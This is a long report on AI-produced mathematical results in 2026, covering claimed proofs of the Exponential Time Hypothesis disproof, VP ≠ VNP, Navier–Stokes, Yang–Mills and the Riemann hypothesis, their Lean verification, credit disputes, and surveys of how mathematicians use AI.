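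On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair arguments or clarify conditions. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they are only the ones in which someone found a problem within days. thezvi argues that mathematicians eager to find mistakes would already have found many more if the proofs were unreliable. That is some reassurance about the famous problems, but less about the others, because many of the papers run to over 100 pages and few people are qualified to read them.

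Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. One of the best-known problems in the release is whether an algorithm can decide, for any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, if it has a solution in fractions. This one does, with x = 3 and y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. To extend that result to fractions, they had looked for a formula of a certain type that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, but it relies on two other new results from the same release. Outside experts had confirmed neither, and a mistake in either could invalidate the proof.

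### What the missing records would show

OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve, and at present only OpenAI can examine the failures. A list of them would show whether they were concentrated in certain fields, or among problems that seem to need new theory. Full records of the failed attempts could also help explain them. If the model often found a promising approach but couldn't carry it through a long argument, the main obstacle would be the length of the work, whereas missing ideas would be a better explanation if it rarely found an approach at all.

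Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. According to thezvi, the prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open", and to present a full solution. Barreto and Price had similarly got better results from GPT-5.2 by making Erdős problems seem easier. Without the other prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether some of them contained mathematical hints, which would mean those results were not autonomous.

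The summaries cannot replace the original reasoning. Yuen read the one for his problem in the August release and found it "interesting but opaque", because it goes straight from the problem to the key idea. A reader cannot tell whether the model remembered a similar trick, tried hundreds of alternatives or found the idea directly. These would be very different kinds of thinking, with different implications for what more computing could achieve.

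### Faster algorithms than anyone expected

On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice of values takes 2^n steps. Better methods reduce the 2 to about 1.3, and the hypothesis is that no method can bring this number arbitrarily close to 1.

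OpenAI's algorithm would bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which computer scientists consider harder than finding out whether one exists. It doesn't run in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of n, so it leaves the P versus NP problem open. But hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to show that other problems have no fast algorithm. If the hypothesis is false, those problems may be easier than computer scientists believed.

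Anthropic published its own disproof a few hours later. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that each company dated its model's discovery to 16 October, and that Anthropic said Claude had found the core algorithm without human input. If the dates are right, the best models in general could probably solve the problem by then, and a single lucky run is a less likely explanation.

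Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organize a review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they stressed their involvement was not a certification.

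OpenAI announced a result in analysis on the same day. A wave can focus sharply at a single moment, and Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture limits how strongly it can do so on average over a period of time. OpenAI said its models had proved the conjecture in every dimension, which would imply the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction, the continuous version of the Kakeya sets that AlphaEvolve built on grids. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must have the full dimension of the space around it. People had proved this in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof for four dimensions, and less than three weeks later the company claimed the remaining dimensions. It published the model's output for specialists to study, according to Hindustan Times'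 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

### What efficient computation cannot do

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and columns, each combines about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand operations. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the conjecture implies that none exists.

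This went far beyond an August result, in which Astra showed that any formula for the permanent of an n by n table needs at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations. The November proofs, if correct, show that no fixed power of n is enough, even for methods that can reuse intermediate results. Root.cz (2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean proof passed three independently written checking programs. Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its work, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

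OpenAI published nine more papers the next day. One completes its October work on matrix multiplication. The number of operations needed to multiply two n by n matrices grows like a power of n, and mathematicians want the smallest possible exponent. The standard method has an exponent of 3. Repeatedly applying AlphaEvolve's method for 4 by 4 matrices, which uses 48 multiplications, gives about 2.79, and the best earlier methods had reached about 2.37. In October, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, so doubling n multiplies the number of operations by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the standard method.

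Many researchers had hoped to get arbitrarily close to 2, the lowest exponent imaginable, since the answer alone has n² entries. The new paper rules this out by showing that any method needs at least

½ · n^(9/4)

multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the argument. It starts from a different task, which is to check that several lists contain no repeated entries. An exponent below 2.25 would make it possible to do this with fewer operations than an earlier theorem allows. For 4 by 4 matrices the bound guarantees only 12 multiplications, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48, so it mainly matters for very large matrices. The Lean proof covers only methods that do not use division, whereas the paper allows division as well.

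Another paper concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal with n values, the standard fast method takes about n log n operations. OpenAI claims that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method of a certain standard type can do better. For a million values, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Whether this saves time in practice depends on the new method's other overhead.

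The table shows where the results stood in the available reports by late November.

| Result | Announced | Checked in Lean | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten August results | 1 August | All ten | Thom praised the non-sofic group; no full review of all ten |
| 372 October results | 6 October | 42% of main results by 10 October | No general endorsement; 3 manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised |
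| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | 26 October, by two companies | Yes, with a slightly weaker time bound in OpenAI's version | Under review |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | 26 October | No check reported | No acceptance reported |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November, by two companies | Yes | Not yet |
| Matrix exponent exactly 2.25 | 24 November | Only for methods without division | Not yet |
| Faster Fourier transform | 24 November | Main claims | Not yet |

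Root.cz reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, a companion paper on that geometry is the basis for the new limit on matrix multiplication. In July, Epoch AI wrote that no AI system had developed a new theory to solve a problem. This framework might be the first exception, although it builds on a theory of tensors that Strassen began in the 1980s. Specialists will have to read the proofs to decide how much of the framework is new.

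## Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI said that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Three other results of autumn 2026, on the Millennium Prize Problems, took much longer stretches of connected work. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000. Before September, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

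### Navier–Stokes: a breakdown with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If the fluid cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side lists the forces on it, so this is Newton's second law. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly stays smooth for ever, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Such a breakdown is called a singularity.

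The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements.

| | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Smooth | Some smooth start and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Smooth | The same |

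OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem. In its construction, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up, until the speed becomes infinite while the total energy remains finite.

The outside force gives a solver some freedom. One can pick a flow with a singularity first and then calculate the force it would need:

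f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Near the singularity the terms on the right become enormous, and for most flows f does too. Such a flow would prove nothing, since an infinite force can produce an infinite speed. The terms have to cancel so precisely that f stays smooth even at the moment of breakdown, and OpenAI's system found a flow for which they do. The system's proof leaves A and B open, so a fluid with no outside force may still stay smooth for ever.

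Much of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build a singularity from infinitely many layers, each of which is a flow without a singularity. By 2023 they had used this idea on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular for the Clay problem. Most specialists were following a different approach, based on computer simulations. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The AI system therefore started with a promising method but still had to make the total force smooth.

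### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI began setting groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B and others C or D. OpenAI also gave the agents easier questions. Nearly 100 agents answered one of these in about 50 hours, showing that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without an outside force.

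OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

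The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens of text and 2.7 million messages between agents. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, whereas OpenAI had put the cost of finding its ten August results at about $2,000. The work is an example of thought-bound acceleration, because many agents thinking in parallel finished in days a step that specialists had not managed in years.

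The agents were not strictly autonomous, because people chose which problem should get the most computing and arranged for ideas to move between groups. OpenAI says its staff contributed no mathematical ideas and that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own work. Still, the 88 hours are weaker evidence that the agents can handle long tasks than an uninterrupted run would be, because nobody knows whether they would have dropped the less promising approaches themselves.

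On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, Lean's kernel has checked only the proof in the code, not the argument in the paper.

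### The dispute over unpublished work

The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who worked on the problem in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. They had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and had made mostly slow progress for a year. By 22 August they had a Lean proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

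They wanted to write the work up properly. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. But they felt they had to publish early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Their three papers appeared late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, with an apology from Buckmaster that one was "AI slop".

Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models, and benefited from it. He also alleged that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times.

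OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it contacted the pair after finishing the Lean check on 6 September, believing that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. By its account, it offered a joint announcement recognizing their priority, and only then learned that their result was about the Euler equations. OpenAI accepts that the pair proved that result first, but says that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler theorem is different because it involves no outside force.

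OpenAI also concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. If this happened, the agents may have started with some unpublished human ideas, and outsiders cannot measure how much those ideas helped. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

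The rumour was wrong but useful, because it suggested that at least one Millennium problem was within reach, which is encouragement that people working on an open problem seldom have. Still, neither the rumour nor any leaked idea would fully account for the result, since Buckmaster and Alpöge themselves had no verified proof for Navier–Stokes.

### Yang–Mills: existence without the mass gap

Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but physicists obtain them by approximations, and nobody had shown that an exact theory lay behind them. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) describes what a solver must prove for every compact simple gauge group (the type of symmetry that determines the version of the theory). The solver must show that the quantum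 theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, but it made no claim about the mass gap. According to the announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the ordinary-language proof dates from 9 September, and its translation into Lean was finished five weeks later, on 16 October. OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems at the start of September, so if this proof came out of that effort, the model found it in about a week.

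The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. Yang–Mills theory is easy to define if a grid of separate points replaces space-time. The hard part is to show that the theory still makes sense as the points move closer together, and Balaban developed long, very technical estimates to control this. Edward Witten, who wrote the official problem description with Arthur Jaffe, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had "no obvious showstoppers". He believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s."

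If Witten is right, the existence question stayed open for decades mainly because few people could do this kind of work and fewer still wanted to spend years on it. An AI system that can be copied as often as its owner can afford removes that shortage. Witten is less optimistic about the mass gap, because he knows of no earlier work that would give an AI system a similar start. He guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a proof is far off.

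The labour explanation looks a little too simple given his own description of the problem. Jaffe and Witten wrote that known methods could probably be extended to construct the theory in a finite space that closes up on itself, but they saw no method for then letting that space grow to infinite size, as the prize problem requires. A proof therefore needed more than Balaban's estimates, unless it avoided that difficulty.

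Woit, who writes about mathematics and physics at Columbia University, argues that it did. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he quotes a passage in which Jaffe and Witten rule out "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. Compactness guarantees that a bounded sequence has at least one limit along some selection of its terms, but there may be several. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has two, because its odd terms are all 0 and its even terms are all 1. An existence proof of this kind shows that the approximations lead to at least one theory, but physicists may learn little about that theory from it. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the Lean code itself says it does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

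OpenAI had given the material to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross and including Jaffe and Michael Douglas. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the model had proved existence. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but held back the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand". Mathematicians advising OpenAI on how to release its results had already called for immediate publication. The committee released the proof later in November, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026).

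So far the dispute is about how much of the prize problem the theorem solves. The committee regards the existence part as proved, while Woit says that the claim to have solved half the problem is untrue. Lean cannot settle this, and here even the statement check depends on how experts interpret the word "exists". If Woit is right, the proof is even stronger evidence for the labour explanation, because the model did the long calculation that Balaban's work had prepared and left undone the parts that seemed to need a new idea.

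Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, draws a similar lesson in the HeadTopics article. He thinks the result shows that language models can carry out long, technically difficult arguments when the target is fixed, a strategy exists and a computer can check each line. He says that choosing the right physical principles for a theory of quantum gravity is a different kind of task.

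OpenAI's wider claims are more doubtful. It also announced existence proofs for the full theory of the strong force and for what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. Woit objects that the second contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model uses to give particles mass, and he describes the committee's assessments of both as highly incomplete. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman say they too have an existence proof for Yang–Mills in four dimensions. Woit says it consists of tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

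### The Riemann hypothesis: six weeks with Claude

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion, for instance, and the usual estimate is 1,701 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to x can never grow much faster than √x, which is about 31,600 when x is a billion.

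Anthropic had tried the problem before. By its own account, it asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, and Claude could not, but the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function as an unintended by-product. Alpöge was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who examined that work. Between then and November, he took a direct part in the search, and Anthropic gave him an internal version of Claude. It is unclear from this how much of the difference came from him and how much from the model.

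On 20 November, Alpöge published a four-page statement listing dated steps. He dates the start of serious work to 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He first tried to adapt existing techniques, and by 20 October he was looking at the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods. The last entry, for 16 November, contains only "GRH", short for the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

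The starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem. Take the equation

y² = x³ + x + 1

and keep only the remainders when both sides are divided by a prime p. With p = 5 there are eight solutions. For example, x = 2 gives 11, which leaves remainder 1, so y can be 1 or 4. In general the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 5 the difference is 3, and the limit is about 4.5. A square-root limit of this kind corresponds to the one that the Riemann hypothesis gives for primes.

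Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial with a repeated zero at every x where the right-hand side is a non-zero square. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, has a zero at 2 that counts three times. If there are N such values of x, and each counts at least m times, the degree D of the polynomial must be at least mN, so

N ≤ D/m

Stepanov found polynomials with D small enough to make this limit p/2 plus a multiple of √p. Since each such x gives two values of y, the number of solutions is at most about p plus a multiple of √p. A similar argument gives the lower limit.

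Mathematicians can show that a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it and checking that the derivatives are zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no equivalent test, because there is no way to differentiate a number such as 7. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

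On this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied decisive steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not an expert in the mathematics Claude used there, and that his explanation of it, based partly on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". His account is the only detailed evidence about who did what, and he is an Anthropic employee who wrote it in the week the company went public. Still, the result is not autonomous, because a person directed the project, and the six weeks measure what he and Claude could do together.

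### Seventeen million lines

The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The statement it proves was easier to check than its size suggests, because people had written it well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put a formal version of the hypothesis into Mathlib. It amounts to this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
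  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) is zero and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib assigns it a value there, much as it does for 1/0, so the definition excludes that point. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. For Yang–Mills, people had to judge whether a new formal statement captured the problem.

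When the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof on 21 November, they used several programs besides Lean's own kernel. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This largely answers Vaishnavi Sundararajan's worry about bugs in the kernel. The programs read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

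Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks. All the files compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. The checker Con-leche accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes, and another checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

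The joint certification covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for instance, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof does not extend to the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

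The number of lines is a poor measure of the argument's length, because Lean proofs can become enormous when Mathlib lacks the theorems they need, as happened when the 18-page unit distance proof was formalized. Alpöge expects others to shorten his argument drastically, "likely immediately". He also mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologized for a joke about that figure, so the page count is no more reliable.

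Translation into Lean had become much faster by then. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic said on 9 November that it could now repeat its 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This helps explain how 17 million lines could be ready four days after the last step in Alpöge's timeline, although he may have begun translating parts of the argument earlier.

By early December there was still no complete human-readable proof. Alpöge intends to write one, and Rubinstein has published a draft explaining some of the methods. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

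The Clay Institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI has said it will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the Riemann hypothesis prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

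## How fast mathematicians take up AI and absorb its results

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after Alpöge announced it, but two weeks later mathematicians still had no complete version they could read. A result becomes useful to the profession in roughly five stages: someone gets access to a capable model, they learn to use it, people or programs check the proof, other mathematicians come to understand it, and it appears online or in a journal. The time each stage takes varies widely.

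| Stage | A fast case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Astra: about a month between its August results and its release | The 2025 gold-level model: an expected wait of several months |
| Learning to use it | Acknowledged use in preprints: from 4% to 25% in four months | No good figure |
| Checking | The Riemann hypothesis: one day | The ternary Goldbach conjecture: about thirteen years |
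| Understanding | The unit distance disproof: others used its idea in about a week | A special case of the Hodge conjecture: still obscure after seven weeks |
| Publication | OpenAI's October manuscripts: online on the day of the announcement | AlphaProof's methods: more than a year |

Proof checking has changed the most. The ternary Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Harald Helfgott of France's National Center for Scientific Research claimed a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version had passed verification by 10 November 2026. As recently as May, Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors. In November the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building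 blocks of all finite groups. The published proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 of the papers.

There is no sign yet of a similar change in how quickly people understand proofs. OpenAI published its proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture as part of a release on 6 October. Nobody outside the company could run the model that had found it, but mathematicians could start using the theorem before the proof had passed independent checks. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the theorem had removed several technical difficulties from his work, according to 72news.ru. In late November the proof had still not passed those checks, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. He was glad to have an answer but thought that the way it had arrived put everyone in a very strange position. Until somebody checks the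 proof, a mistake in it could undermine whatever he builds on it.

Mathematicians absorbed the unit distance disproof much faster, partly because its argument is short and uses known theory. A proof of more than a thousand pages, like the one for Yang–Mills, will probably take them far longer to absorb, even if Lean checks it quickly.

### Delays at the companies and delays among mathematicians

AI companies decide when mathematicians get access to their models. After the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI planned to let mathematicians test its gold-level model, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reported that the improvements behind it would take several months to reach commercial products. OpenAI also withheld the model behind the October 2026 results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI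 consults, warned that withholding models could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*.

Companies can be slow to share their methods, too. Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology told Scientific American that they often keep important details private, citing the long wait for AlphaProof's methods. After the unit distance announcement, the historian Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University complained to the New York Times that OpenAI had kept secret the basic information needed to judge the result (reproduced in New Savanna, 2026). OpenAI did publish the prompt.

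Mathematicians are responsible for some of the delay. Claude Fable could solve at least some of the ten August problems before anyone asked it to. The Decoder reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thinks most mathematicians don't realize what the models can already do. A new release reaches all its users on the same day, but each of them has to find out what it can do, and some don't want to. A mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh develops ideas without AI and compares them to children, who need years to grow.

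### What anyone has measured

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of mathematicians who use AI. The best available evidence comes from acknowledgments of AI use in preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that 4% of mathematics preprints on arXiv, the main preprint site, acknowledged AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

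In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, describes a count he made by hand. He opened every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September.

| What the paper disclosed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
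| No use of AI | 6 | 3.9% |

If all the statements are true, AI helped with the mathematics in at least 35% of the papers and at most 91%, depending on how many of the 85 papers without a statement also had its help. Among the 67 papers with a statement, the share is 79%, but authors who used AI have more reason to include one. Of all the papers, 40% acknowledged some use of AI, compared with Abrishami's 25% for August. Use may well have kept growing, but De Bie looked at only two fields, in the week after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

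Acknowledgements can also become more common because authors grow more candid. Researchers at Peking University studied more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that only about one in 40 of those suspected of AI writing disclosed it (*Fear of stigma blamed*, Times Higher Education, 2026). De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. The requirement should improve the record, but it will make a later rise in acknowledgements hard to interpret.

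*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages sent to OpenAI's product by 1,819 academics in seven fields, including mathematics. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it. Everyone in the sample had joined OpenAI's plan for academics, so the study cannot show how common AI use is among mathematicians generally.

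Surveys have mostly asked how people feel about AI. Woodruff's *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) presents anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions in at least five countries. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, 55% of the 268 respondents disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. AI had left 77% less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated. About 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in mathematics since mid-July, though VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* puts this figure at nearly 76%. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, but the survey closed just after the October release, so most of the answers predate it. If many of these respondents do leave, there will be fewer mathematicians to read and explain the new proofs.

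Two later attempts to learn more also have limits. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol says that his October questionnaire for researchers "isn't intended as a rigorous survey" (Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*). A poll circulating by mid-November accepts only people who have published a journal article in the past five years. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, pointed out that this excludes recent graduates whose first paper is still under review.

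There is no good count of the mathematicians who use Lean. The amount of Lean code was once a rough guide to how many people were writing it, but AI agents can now produce millions of lines in days. Mathematicians can also now obtain a formal proof without learning Lean.

### A day for weeks of work

Individual accounts give a better sense of the time AI can save. Saha spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks, and compares his new role to a conductor's. If "weeks" means two working weeks, that is a tenfold speed-up. W. T. Gowers had spent a lot of time on two problems that a later model, which he calls GPT 5.6 Pro, solved at the first attempt. He found this "not particularly pleasant", although he was glad to have the solutions. Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand told Coda Story that Claude took less than 30 minutes to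 solve a problem he had failed to solve. He was relieved that he could stop pursuing a dead end.

None of the three chose his examples at random, and a day lost to a plausible but wrong proof is less memorable. A reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at their profession's main congress in July 2026 for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. A fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways and expected it to complement their work. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, expected it to surpass professional mathematicians "very shortly".

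Opinions have also changed quickly. According to Mediafax, Gowers, who was sceptical in November 2025, later told Sky News that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within 2026.

### The objections

A group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and its website lists 4,443 signatories. It argues that because universities are short of money, researchers have an incentive to work with technology companies on unequal terms, and may then prioritize questions that AI can handle easily over questions that experts consider important. The declaration also objects to using particular mathematical tasks to measure a commercial product's general reasoning. That objection applies to any attempt to predict progress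 in other fields from a list of solved problems.

In September, 25 leading mathematicians, all of them Fields medallists according to Hindustan Times, signed an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. When people did all the solving, the proxy was fairly good, because someone who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could teach it. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone understanding it. The signatories also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

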